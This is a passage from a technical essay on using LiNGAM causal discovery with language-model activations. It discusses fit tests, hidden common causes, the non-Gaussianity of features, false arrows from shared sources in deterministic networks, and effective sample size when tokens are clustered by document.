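Schkoda and Drton applied their tests to 99 two-variable datasets from an enlarged version of Mooij and colleagues' collection. At the 5 percent level, the combined test accepted a linear model without a hidden common cause for 53 pairs and a linear model with one hidden common cause for 78. Some of that increase may reflect the second test's lower power rather than real hidden causes.

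The number of accepted pairs also depends greatly on the test. For the model without a hidden common cause, Schkoda and Drton compared four:

| Test | Pairs accepted, of 99 |
|---|---|
| Independence of noise terms estimated by ICA | 13 |
| Determinant rule only | 50 |
| Determinant rule and third-moment condition | 53 |
| Both conditions, by averaging over random subsets of rows | 77 |

The test that accepted 77 pairs generally had the lowest power in simulations, so many of its acceptances are probably weak evidence that the model fits. The ICA-based test's results are harder to explain, because it rejected far more of the real pairs than the determinant rule did, even though the two had similar power in most simulations. Either real data violate the model in ways the simulations didn't cover, or the ICA-based test rejects too often on real data. A report that a model passed a fit test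 is therefore incomplete without the name of the test and some idea of its power.

The determinant test takes about 8 milliseconds for two variables, compared with 158 seconds for the ICA-based one, and Schkoda and Drton consider it practical for about 30 variables. But passing it gives no information about direction, so the analyst needs another method to choose the arrows. For example, linear Gaussian data always satisfy the rule, although either direction fits them equally well.

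### Hidden common causes in part of a graph

One hidden common cause of two variables can make a fit test reject a 20-variable graph, even if most of the arrows are correct. *ParceLiNGAM* (2013) presents an algorithm that looks for subsets of variables, or parcels, that no hidden common cause affects, by testing whether the estimated noise terms are independent. It orders the variables where it can and leaves the rest of the order undecided.

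Maeda and Shimizu proposed RCD (repetitive causal discovery) in 2020. It works up from small groups of variables, first looking for ancestors, then removing their influence and testing the remaining variables again. If two variables stay dependent and neither direction leaves an independent residual, RCD joins them with a two-headed arrow, which stands for a hidden common cause. In the lingam package, both methods mark an undecided pair with "not a number" instead of a coefficient, which means the effect is unknown, not zero.

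These marks are more informative than a forced choice, but they rest on the same independence tests. Curvature can also leave dependent residuals, so a two-headed arrow may not indicate a hidden cause. In a small sample, the opposite error is likely because the tests rarely reject, so a pair with a hidden common cause may receive an ordinary arrow.

### Limits on error control

Genin and Mayo-Wilson (2020) studied the case where all of LiNGAM's assumptions hold and an arrow is known to connect two variables. As Genin (2021) summarises their result in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, for any error rate an analyst chooses, such as 5 percent, some method will give the wrong direction no more often than that at every sample size and will eventually find the right one. To achieve this, the method must be free to withhold an answer.

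No fixed sample size is large enough for a method to reliably find the causal direction in every LiNGAM model. At any sample size, some models have effects so weak, or noise so close to Gaussian, that both directions would produce almost the same data. A method that always chooses a direction, as DirectLiNGAM does, must then be wrong at least about half the time for at least one of the two directions.

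If hidden common causes are possible, even the limit on wrong answers disappears. Genin proves this with two systems that have opposite arrows but almost identical data. Let z1 and z2 be Gaussian with equal variances, let u1 and u2 be non-Gaussian, and let all four be independent. In the first system, x1 causes x2:

x1 = u1 + (z1 + z2)

x2 = x1 + u2 + (z1 − z2)

The sum and difference of z1 and z2 are independent because both are Gaussian, so this is an ordinary LiNGAM model with two independent, non-Gaussian noise terms. In the second system, x2 causes x1, and z1 and u2 are hidden common causes:

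x2 = u1 + u2 + 2z1

x1 = x2 − u2 − z1 + z2

Substitution shows that both systems give x1 = u1 + z1 + z2 and x2 = u1 + u2 + 2z1.

As written, the second system is a special case, because z1 and z2 are exactly Gaussian and the two effects of u2 on x1 cancel exactly. Genin adds a little non-Gaussian noise to z1 and z2 and makes the cancellation slightly incomplete. The modified system has only non-Gaussian sources and satisfies faithfulness, yet its data can be arbitrarily close to the first system's. So any method that eventually finds the right arrow in the first system will, at some sample size, report the wrong arrow with high confidence in some version of the second.

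The limit on wrong answers holds again under stronger assumptions. For example, it holds if the effects satisfy faithfulness, all the noise is bounded, and the analyst knows upper limits on the size of the effects and the number of hidden variables. Even these assumptions don't give a sample size that guarantees an answer.

### Different systems with the same data

Passing a fit test shows that the data are compatible with a model, at least as far as the test can tell. It doesn't rule out other systems that would produce the same data. Sometimes the match is exact and needs no Gaussian noise, as in an example that Genin takes from Salehkaleybar and colleagues. With convenient numbers, one version has a hidden common cause h:

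x1 = h + e1

x2 = −x1 + 2h + e2

In the other version, h and e1 exchange roles. Now e1 is the hidden common cause and h is the noise term of x1:

x1 = h + e1

x2 = x1 − 2e1 + e2

In both versions x2 equals h − e1 + e2, so every dataset fits them equally well. Both also satisfy faithfulness and have an arrow from x1 to x2. But raising x1 by one unit lowers x2 by one unit in the first version and raises it by one unit in the second. A test for a linear model with one hidden common cause should accept both, and more observational data would not reveal the sign of the effect. A graph fitted to activations can likewise pass every fit test and still have a wrong arrow, but in a network a researcher can set x1 to a new value and see which way x2 moves.

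## Are network activations non-Gaussian?

LiNGAM uses the non-Gaussian shape of the noise to infer which way a causal arrow points, so it fails when activations are too close to Gaussian. Many activations are far from Gaussian, but this depends mostly on which variables the analyst chooses. A direction in activation space that responds to one word can have an excess kurtosis in the hundreds, while most random directions in the same layer are nearly Gaussian.

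LiNGAM's non-Gaussianity requirement applies to the noise terms, so a histogram of activations doesn't settle the question. Suppose x1 is Laplace and x2 = x1 + e2, where e2 is Gaussian and has the same variance as x1. Then x2 has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, even though its own noise term has an excess kurtosis of 0. Conversely, if x2 is the sum of 99 independent Laplace causes and a Laplace noise term, all with the same variance, its excess kurtosis is only 0.03, even though its noise term has an excess kurtosis of 3. Under LiNGAM's model, a non-Gaussian activation shows that some noise term is non-Gaussian, but that term may belong to an upstream variable.

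### Single features and sums of features

A feature that is zero on most inputs and drawn from a standard Gaussian on a fraction p of them has an average square of p and an average fourth power of 3p. Its excess kurtosis is therefore 3p/p² − 3, or 3/p − 3, which is 297 at p = 0.01. If the feature takes the absolute value of the Gaussian instead, so that it is never negative, the excess kurtosis is about 296.

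Real features can be even rarer. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses an SAE with about 16,000 features, about 68 of them active on a typical token. The average feature is therefore active on about 0.4 percent of tokens, and at that rate the formula gives an excess kurtosis of more than 700.

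Summing 1,000 independent, equally weighted features with p = 0.01 reduces the excess kurtosis from 297 for each feature to 297/1,000, or about 0.3, for the sum. FastICA relies on this effect, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes as the classical motivation for ICA.

The rough rule from the two-variable case is that LiNGAM needs about 64/k² rows when the noise terms have excess kurtosis k, or about 700 rows for k = 0.3. A sum of 10,000 features would have k = 0.03 and need about 70,000 rows, which is still easy to collect from a network. The calculation assumes that the features are independent and equally weighted. If a few features dominate the sum, or many tend to be active together, the sum will usually be further from Gaussian.

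### From random networks to trained ones

The idea that activations should be Gaussian comes partly from theory about untrained networks. In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed that the output of a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes Gaussian as the layer grows wider. His result holds the input fixed and varies the weights, while a LiNGAM analysis would use a single trained network and many inputs. A 1984 result by Diaconis and Freedman is closer to this situation. If high-dimensional data vectors have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, their projections onto most directions have a nearly Gaussian distribution.

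Training makes some directions much less Gaussian. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) followed three image networks through training and found that the non-Gaussianity of projections onto their filters rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then levelled off.

In language models, the change depends on the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models with 194 million parameters and tracked the excess kurtosis of their activations, averaged over layers.

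| Model | After 12,000 steps | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream, AdamW optimizer | 3,204 | 23,142 |
| Standard residual stream, KL Shampoo optimizer | 39.5 | 115 |
| No residual stream, KL Shampoo optimizer | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last two models differ only in whether they have a residual stream. In the model without one, each layer replaces the old vector with new weighted sums of many coordinates, which reduces the excess kurtosis, as in the sum of 1,000 features. A residual stream makes each layer add to the old vector instead, so heavy tails from earlier layers remain. Almost all language models have a residual stream, so the near-Gaussian case is unusual.

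However, residual activations aren't always heavy-tailed. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports that a GPT-2-style model trained with another optimizer, Muon, had approximately Gaussian residual activations throughout training. In the same model, the inputs to the first block's nonlinearity were strongly non-Gaussian.

### Very large activations

The very large figures for AdamW probably overstate the signal LiNGAM can use. LiNGAM treats each coordinate as a variable, so the relevant kurtosis is measured for one coordinate over many inputs. Much of the research on kurtosis concerns quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), where the spread across coordinates also matters. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), for example, computes kurtosis over the coordinates of a single vector.

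The two quantities can be completely different. Suppose a layer has 768 jointly Gaussian coordinates, of which 767 have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100. A histogram of all their values would have an excess kurtosis of nearly 2,000, but LiNGAM couldn't identify the direction of any causal effect between them. Ji and colleagues' histograms appear to pool each layer this way.

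*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measures each coordinate separately and finds higher kurtosis in early layers than in deep ones. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) finds the opposite trend in a fine-tuned model, where kurtosis rises from 9 at the embeddings to 271 at layer 11 (a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3). An analyst therefore can't assume that activations will be more non-Gaussian at a particular depth.

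A few coordinates also take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these massive activations occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. Their size varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a maximum of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

If a coordinate takes the same huge value at the first token of every 1,000-token document and stays near zero elsewhere, its excess kurtosis is about 1,000. This high kurtosis reflects only the token's position and disappears if the analyst drops the first tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) checks for such cases by dividing a coordinate's size on the first token by its size over all tokens.

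Other outlier coordinates are large at every position but vary little. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tests how a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer uses its dominant coordinate. Deleting the coordinate from the input to attention raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.7 to 449. Replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.9, so the model mostly needed the coordinate's constant part. LiNGAM learns only from variation, so a coordinate that is essential to the model can still be almost useless as a variable in the graph.

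### Neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured the distribution of each neuron over 100 million tokens. It compared networks trained from different random starting points and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other networks. These neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis, as a detector of one rare feature would. The remaining neurons usually had the same skewness and kurtosis as a Gaussian.

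Those measurements describe each neuron's input, before the nonlinear step that produces its output. That step changes the shape of the distribution. If it replaces negative values with zero, a standard Gaussian input gives an output with a skewness of 1.6 and an excess kurtosis of 2.4. GPT-2 uses a smoother function with a similar effect. An analyst could therefore use the outputs to get variables that are further from Gaussian, but the outputs are nonlinear functions of whatever feeds the neuron, and nonlinearity can cause LiNGAM to draw arrows backwards.

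Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, examined the coordinates of hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B, separately for each kind of text, such as sports or business news. They describe the distributions as approximately normal because more than 90 percent of coordinates had a cumulative distribution within 0.1 of a Gaussian's at every point. That criterion is too loose to rule out LiNGAM. Laplace and uniform variables would also meet it, since their cumulative distributions stay within about 0.06 of a Gaussian's, and LiNGAM works well with both.

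Haider and colleagues report more useful figures, with average excess kurtosis ranging from 0.16 to 0.99 across five datasets. The rough rule gives 2,500 rows for the lowest value and 65 for the highest. The kurtosis values are averages over all coordinates, so some coordinates may be much closer to Gaussian.

Activations can be nearly Gaussian within each kind of text and clearly non-Gaussian overall. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a collection of Gaussian regions. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians whose centres are two standard deviations apart has an excess kurtosis of −0.5, compared with 0 for a single Gaussian. If the regions correspond to topics, the non-Gaussian shape comes from a hidden common cause that shifts many activations together. Restricting the data to one topic would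 remove that cause, but also much of the non-Gaussianity that LiNGAM uses.

### The least Gaussian directions

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected a million activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and divided each vector by its length. They then used FastICA, a common choice for the first step of ICA-LiNGAM, to find the least Gaussian directions. For comparison, they measured non-Gaussianity in the same layers along the directions of public SAE features and along 32,768 random directions per layer.

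In all three models the random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had higher excess kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest. Four of the ICA directions in GPT-2 Small show the range:

| What the direction responds to | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| The word "after" | 298 |
| Scientific citations | 33 |
| Language about gaming | 31 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 23 |

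The first value almost exactly matches the formula's result for a feature active on 1 percent of inputs. Directions that depend on more of the preceding text tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. This is slightly inconvenient, because a researcher would probably rather include a topic or an earlier event in a causal graph than the word "after". Even a kurtosis of 23 is far more than LiNGAM needs.

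The result for random directions may depend on dividing each activation vector by its length. Vectors of equal length satisfy one of Diaconis and Freedman's conditions, whereas a few very long vectors could give even a random direction heavy tails. With a million raw vectors per layer, FastICA met its strict convergence criterion in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers, compared with 8 after the division. ICA-LiNGAM might also fail to converge on raw activations.

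Chen and colleagues assume that at most one noise term is Gaussian. They used random Gaussian matrices to compress language models' hidden states to 30 columns before inferring their graph of story parts. The compressed data keep the non-Gaussian signal if, as their model assumes, a few non-Gaussian sources generate the hidden states. But if thousands of sparse features generate them, most of the 30 columns, and most combinations of those columns, will be close to Gaussian.

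A search for non-Gaussian directions also finds some by chance. Among n vectors of Gaussian noise with d coordinates each, the direction that points at one vector gives that vector a projection of about √d, while the others' projections are typically about 1. The large projection adds d²/n to the average fourth power, so when n is much larger than d, the measured excess kurtosis is about d²/n even though the true value is zero. With a million vectors, this is 0.6 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, and about 5 for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304. With only 1,000 vectors, the large projection also raises the variance noticeably, so d²/n is no longer accurate, and the excess kurtosis for GPT-2 Small would be about 190.

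Liu and Han measured kurtosis on the same corpus they used for fitting, so their figures probably include some of this selection effect. The effect is much too small to explain the four examples, and the directions also responded as expected to new sentences. The "after" direction had a score of −22.4 on one new sentence containing "after" and −1.0 on the same sentence with "when" in its place. Fitting the directions on some documents and measuring their kurtosis on others would remove the selection effect.

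A more basic problem with using ICA directions as LiNGAM variables is that FastICA makes its components exactly uncorrelated in the data it fits. A linear regression of one on another therefore gives a coefficient of zero, and the graph for a single layer has no arrows. In ICA-LiNGAM, the components are estimates of the noise terms, and the variables are mixtures of them. If a layer's coordinates followed a LiNGAM model, Liu and Han's results would be good evidence that the noise terms are non-Gaussian. But FastICA returns the layer's least Gaussian directions whether or not they are independent.

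### Features that are usually zero

An SAE's encoder sets most features to zero on any input, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) explains, and feature values are never negative, according to *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026). A linear equation with independent noise can't produce such values, even though SAE features seem ideal by kurtosis alone.

Let x1 and x2 be two SAE features, with x2 = b x1 + e2. *AcceleratedLiNGAM* (2024) lists continuity among the requirements for LiNGAM's noise terms, but if e2 were continuous, x2 would almost never be exactly zero. Even without that requirement, e2 can never be negative, because x2 equals e2 when x1 is zero and x2 can't be negative. If b is positive, x2 must then be active whenever x1 is. If b is negative, e2 must always be large enough to offset the largest possible value of x1, since it can't depend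 on x1, so x2 would almost never be zero. Real features needn't work like this. For example, a feature for legal text might make a feature for contracts more likely to activate without activating it every time.

LiNGAM can get the direction wrong on such data. Let A be the feature from the first example, active on 1 percent of inputs, and let B equal A with probability 1/2 and zero otherwise, so that A causes B. Regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 1/2 and a residual of A/2 or −A/2, so A determines the residual's size. Regressing A on B gives a coefficient of 1 and a residual that is zero whenever B is active. After rescaling to variance 1, the covariance between the squared regressor and the squared residual is 299 in the true direction and −1 in the wrong one. A method that chooses the direction with less dependence would report that B causes A, and would do so on nearly every resample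 of a large dataset.

Rare features also provide few informative rows. If two features are independent and each is active on 0.4 percent of tokens, they will be active together on only about 16 tokens in a million.

Analysts have several alternatives to a feature's own value:

- They could use the projection of the activation vector onto the feature's direction, as Liu and Han did for SAEs. The projection is continuous and can be negative, but it also picks up other features with overlapping directions, which makes it more Gaussian.
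- They could keep the zeros and change the model. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (2020) uses hurdle models, which treat whether a variable is zero separately from its value when it isn't. It proves that the data determine the graph under a fairly mild condition, even though the non-zero values can be Gaussian.
- They could use different concept variables. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, argue that activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts given the text. A log-probability varies continuously and is not zero on most inputs, although it can never be positive, so a linear equation with independent noise may still fit badly.

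### The residuals of a fitted model

The most direct test would be to fit a linear model to a chosen set of activations and measure the shape of the residuals' distribution. No published study appears to have done this, although it would take little compute. With 100,000 independent inputs, the standard error of the excess kurtosis would be about 0.015 if the residuals were Gaussian. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a study would need somewhat more data or one token per document.

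*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compares the best linear predictor of what a layer adds to the residual stream with the layer's average slope, in a 12-layer model of the same size class as GPT-2 Small. In theory the two are equal if the layer is linear or its inputs are Gaussian. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, was 0.98 on artificial Gaussian inputs but only 0.44 on real ones. The real inputs must therefore be non-Gaussian, as LiNGAM requires, but the layer must also be nonlinear, which LiNGAM doesn't allow.

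Non-Gaussian residuals wouldn't be enough to justify using LiNGAM, because curvature can also produce them. If x is a standard Gaussian variable and y = x², the best-fitting straight line is flat and the residual has an excess kurtosis of 12, even though there is no noise.

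## Where the noise comes from in a deterministic network

LiNGAM's noise term represents everything that affects a variable other than its measured causes. A language model's forward pass normally involves no randomness, so the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences. Randomness enters only afterwards, when the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities. All the variation in a table of activations therefore comes from the choice of inputs.

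*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) describes the causal structure of a simple feedforward network. The inputs come from outside the system, the architecture is an acyclic graph, and each unit is a fixed nonlinear function of the previous layer. This description doesn't need probabilities, but LiNGAM needs them because it infers causal direction from the noise.

### Measuring every cause

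Suppose an analyst records one coordinate of the residual stream before and after a layer, along with the amounts that attention and the multilayer perceptron add to it. The value after the layer is exactly the sum of the other three, so its noise term is zero, which LiNGAM doesn't allow.

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that observations can't reveal the direction of an exact linear relation between two variables. On a computer, rounding error would make the residuals slightly nonzero, so DirectLiNGAM could choose a direction based on that error.

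Yang and colleagues describe LiNGAM's requirement in terms of sources, the independent influences that enter a system from outside. Each variable needs its own source, which can affect other variables only through that variable, so there must be at least as many sources as variables. This rules out a LiNGAM model of all the neuron inputs in a layer of GPT-2 Small. Each layer has 3,072 neurons whose inputs are weighted sums of the same 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of those inputs are exact linear combinations of the others.

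Other causal discovery methods also have trouble with exact relations. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers a chain X → Y → Z in which X determines Y. Once X is fixed, Y can't vary, so Y and Z look unrelated, and a method that removes arrows when correlations vanish may delete the true arrow Y → Z. Methods that score whole graphs often use the logarithm of the noise variance, which goes to minus infinity as the variance goes to zero.

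Li and colleagues' own algorithm first finds the sets of variables with an exact relation, then searches exhaustively among those variables and their neighbours. It can handle nonlinear relations but may leave some edges undirected, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes. An analyst who has measured every relevant part of a network could satisfy that assumption, but would then already have the graph from the architecture.

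### Two units in the same layer

In practice, an analyst measures only a few features, and the noise term of each measured unit is the contribution of the features left out. This restores the variance that LiNGAM needs, but units in the same layer take their inputs from the same earlier activations, so their noise terms often share sources.

Suppose two units in one layer compute

h1 = s1

h2 = s1 + s2,

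where s1 and s2 are independent input features, each with a Laplace distribution and variance 1. The analyst records only h1 and h2. Since h1 equals s1, the second equation can also be written as

h2 = h1 + s2.

This is the two-variable LiNGAM model, with s2 as the noise in h2. Regressing h2 on h1 leaves the residual s2, which is independent of h1. Regressing h1 on h2 leaves a residual that is dependent on h2, and the covariance between their squares is 1.5, as in the earlier example with Laplace noise. As the number of inputs grows, the bootstrap probability of h1 → h2 approaches 1. Fit tests reject the model only at their usual false-alarm rate, because the data come from a distribution that LiNGAM allows.

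But h1 has no effect on h2. The network computes both units from the previous layer, so overwriting h1 leaves h2 unchanged.

| What the researcher does | Average of h2 under LiNGAM's graph | Average of h2 in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Selects inputs on which h1 happens to be 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overwrites h1 with 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Changes the input so that s1 becomes 3 | 3 | 3 |

LiNGAM assumes there is no hidden common cause, and that assumption fails here. The network has no arrow between the units, so their noise terms are s1 and s1 + s2, which have a correlation of 0.71. Both terms are non-Gaussian, so testing for Gaussianity would not have revealed the problem. Mesters and colleagues remark that non-Gaussianity is often plausible in practice, while independence is harder to justify. Independence is clearly hard to justify when units share inputs, as they do here.

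The hidden cause goes undetected because h1 is an exact copy of it. Stork numbers, by contrast, depend on other things besides land area. Suppose h1 also had its own noise, so that h1 = s1 + n, where n is another independent Laplace variable with variance 1. Regressing h2 on h1 would then leave s1/2 + s2 − n/2, which shares two sources with h1. The covariance of squares would be 1.5 in both directions, and with enough data Prakash and colleagues' two tests would reject both directions. A deterministic network has no such noise unless a researcher adds it.

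### False arrows among more units

A third unit makes matters worse. Let the same layer compute

h1 = s1

h2 = s1 + s2

h3 = s2 + s3,

where all three sources are independent and non-Gaussian. Since s2 equals h2 − h1, the third unit can be written as h3 = h2 − h1 + s3. With unlimited data, LiNGAM returns arrows from h1 to h2, from h2 to h3 and from h1 to h3. All three are false.

Yang and colleagues give a similar example with four variables, in which LiNGAM draws a false arrow in place of a shared source and then adds another to cancel an unwanted effect. Here, the negative arrow from h1 to h3 exactly cancels the path through h2, because h1 and h3 are independent. LiNGAM can return graphs with such cancellations because it doesn't assume faithfulness. An analyst who finds such a cancellation among activations should suspect a shared source.

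Yang and colleagues propose an algorithm that allows exact relations and shared sources. It uses ICA to find which sources each variable contains, then treats x as a possible cause of y only if y contains all of x's sources and at least one more. This rule removes both arrows into h3, because h3 doesn't contain s1. It keeps the arrow from h1 to h2, since h2 contains s1 and the data can't show whether s1 arrived through h1 or directly. Yang and colleagues' conditions for recovering a unique graph exclude this case. In their simulations with five to ten variables, the algorithm was more accurate than ICA-LiNGAM and DirectLiNGAM on systems with shared sources, but its accuracy depended heavily on how well ICA worked.

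Versions of LiNGAM that allow hidden common causes don't help with h1 and h2 either. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists about ten such methods, including ParceLiNGAM and RCD. Those that test for dependent residuals would find none here. According to Yang and colleagues, most linear methods that allow hidden causes still require each measured variable to have a distinct source, and h1 doesn't have one.

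The example depends on h1 giving s2 a weight of exactly zero, and trained weights are rarely exactly zero. But if h1 were s1 + 0.1 s2, the covariance of squares, after rescaling each variable to variance 1, would be about 0.06 for h1 → h2 and still 1.5 for the reverse. LiNGAM would make the same mistake, and a fit test would need a large sample to detect the small misfit.

When both units make substantial use of many sources, fit tests are more useful because usually no LiNGAM model matches the data. If all the weights are non-zero, the Darmois-Skitovich theorem implies that the two units are either dependent or both Gaussian, and either case violates LiNGAM's assumptions. The undetectable errors come from sparse, specialised features, which are also the features that researchers find easiest to interpret.

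### Nonlinear steps and feedback loops

Some of a transformer's operations are linear. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and multiplying by a weight matrix is linear too. Three other operations are not:

- Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its overall size before a layer uses it. If every coordinate doubles, the layer's output stays almost the same, whereas a linear equation with no constant term would predict that it doubles.
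- Attention takes a weighted average of information from different positions. For fixed weights this would be linear, but the weights themselves depend on the activations.
- The units of the multilayer perceptron apply a curved or bent function to their inputs.

A single nonlinearity can reverse an inferred arrow. Let h1 be Laplace with variance 1, and let a unit in the next layer compute h2 = max(0, h1), which sets negative values to zero. When the regressor and residual are each rescaled to variance 1, the covariance of their squares is 6 in the true direction and exactly 0 in the wrong one. An algorithm that used only this measure would conclude that h2 causes h1. A broader measure would find dependence in both directions, so tests based on it would reject both in a large sample.

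A straight line may still be a good approximation over a narrow range of inputs. But Oskin's measurements suggest that it can be a poor one on ordinary text, so the analyst would have to check the fit for the chosen features.

The assumption of no feedback loops is much safer. In a forward pass, an activation can influence only later layers, at its own or later positions in the text. But loops can appear when an analyst combines activations into larger variables. Suppose variable A is the sum of one unit in layer 3 and another in layer 7, and variable B is a unit in layer 5. If the layer-3 unit affects B and B affects the layer-7 unit, A and B cause each other. Geiger and colleagues note that such simplifications often create loops even when the original system has none. Averaging a feature over a generated answer can also create loops, because each generated token becomes part of the input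 for the next.

### What layer order leaves undecided

For most pairs of components, the architecture already determines the direction of any effect, which is the main thing LiNGAM tries to infer. If one unit is in layer 3 and another is in layer 7, any effect must run from layer 3 to layer 7. If both are in the same layer, neither affects the other during a single forward pass, even at different positions in the text. So a LiNGAM arrow between two units in the same layer is false as a claim about components, whatever its bootstrap probability.

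The size of an effect is still unknown, but the correct order isn't enough to estimate it from observations. Suppose a later unit computes

y = 0.5 h1 + 0.5 s1 + s2,

where h1 = s1 again. Half of s1's effect goes through h1 and half bypasses it. The residual stream makes such bypasses routine, because it carries earlier information past each layer. Regressing y on h1 gives a coefficient of 1, but overwriting h1 changes y by only 0.5 per unit. More data would make the estimate of 1 more precise without bringing it closer to 0.5.

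A researcher could calculate the right answer from the weights or measure it by patching. Geiger and colleagues write that, in this sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. The difficulty is finding a simpler description that people can understand and that is still faithful to the computation. LiNGAM might suggest a few variables and relations for such a description, which the researcher could then test.

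LiNGAM could be more useful where layer order doesn't determine which variable causes which. One example is a concept graph, where an arrow might run between a story's setting and its ending. Another is a capability graph, where each row is a different model, so no single forward pass orders the variables. LiNGAM still needs all its assumptions in both cases, but the directions it infers would at least be new information.

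### Randomness from the choice of inputs

The noise terms in LiNGAM stand for unmeasured causes, which don't have to be random in themselves, so determinism alone isn't a good objection to the method. For example, the noise in a weather station's temperature consists of causes such as latitude and nearby lakes. In a deterministic network, activations vary at random when the documents are sampled at random, so they have a probability distribution. The important question is whether each variable has its own separate sources of variation, as LiNGAM requires.

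A LiNGAM model can also summarise this distribution correctly. In the example with h1 and h2, it correctly predicts the average of h2 on inputs where h1 is 3. It also predicts the result of changing the input feature s1, as the table's last row shows. The arrow is right if "h1" means the property of the text that h1 measures, but not if it means the unit itself. Readers are likely to misinterpret the arrow if a report doesn't specify which meaning it uses.

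Bleher demonstrates the difference with small handcrafted networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. To suppress a neuron, he gradually changes the input, lets the unchanged network recompute, and checks which other neurons change. In one network, the first links to appear ran in both directions between the first-layer neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates and a later neuron that detects a quadrant. The later neuron can't affect the first layer, but both respond to the same feature of the input, so changing the input enough to suppress one also changes the other.

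Such a summary applies only to the inputs the analyst sampled. If s1 and s2 had a correlation of 0.5 in another collection of documents, regressing h2 on h1 would give a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1, even though the weights would be the same. Bleher also found that his links were somewhat sensitive to the choice of inputs. An analyst should therefore state which texts the graph came from, and repeat the analysis on another collection before generalising.

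### Tokens from the same document

If all the randomness comes from choosing inputs, the error bars depend on how many independent choices the analyst made. Typically the analyst samples documents and uses every token in them. Tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and a style, so they aren't independent, but LiNGAM and the ordinary bootstrap both treat each token as an independent draw.

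In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined how strongly activations in two language models depend on earlier ones. Combinations of the activation vectors from the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance of the current token's vector. The rows are therefore clearly far from independent, although this doesn't mean that neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.8, because 500 vectors can be combined in many ways.

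The dependence varies between features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, after a feature became active, later activation vectors continued to point partly in its direction. This lasted longer in natural documents than in text spliced together from sentences of different documents. In an autoencoder trained to learn how long each feature should persist, most features were short-lived and a few lasted much longer. The long-lasting ones carried information about the wider context, such as the current subject, so the features that seem most interesting for a causal graph may provide the fewest independent observations.

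The *design effect* measures how much clustering of this kind increases the variance of an average. For clusters of m observations with a within-cluster correlation of ρ, it is

1 + ρ(m − 1),

a formula due to Kish that Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020) explain in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 documents of 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 50.9. The 500,000 tokens are then worth only about 9,800 independent ones, and standard errors that ignore the clustering are about 7 times too small.

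| Documents | Tokens from each | Total tokens | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 | 9,800 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 84,700 |

Taking ten times as many tokens from each document barely increases the effective sample size here, while spreading the same 500,000 tokens over ten times as many documents increases it nearly ninefold. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.1 at every document length. The correlation would probably be lower in very long documents, where most pairs of tokens are far apart, so extra length would help a little more than the table shows.

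Ignoring the clustering can produce strong bootstrap support for one direction even when the two are exactly tied. In a tie, if the bootstrap's standard errors are 7 times too small, about 82 percent of large datasets would give one direction or the other more than 95 percent support, instead of the usual 10 percent. The multiscale correction doesn't solve this, because it also assumes independent rows.

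Real data show the same problem on a smaller scale. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the ratio was only 1.10. Saravanan and colleagues simulated recordings of many neurons from each animal and found that standard tests could have a false positive rate above 45 percent instead of the intended 5 percent.

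### Resampling whole documents

The remedy is to resample the units that the analyst drew independently:

1. From the 1,000 documents, draw 1,000 at random with replacement.
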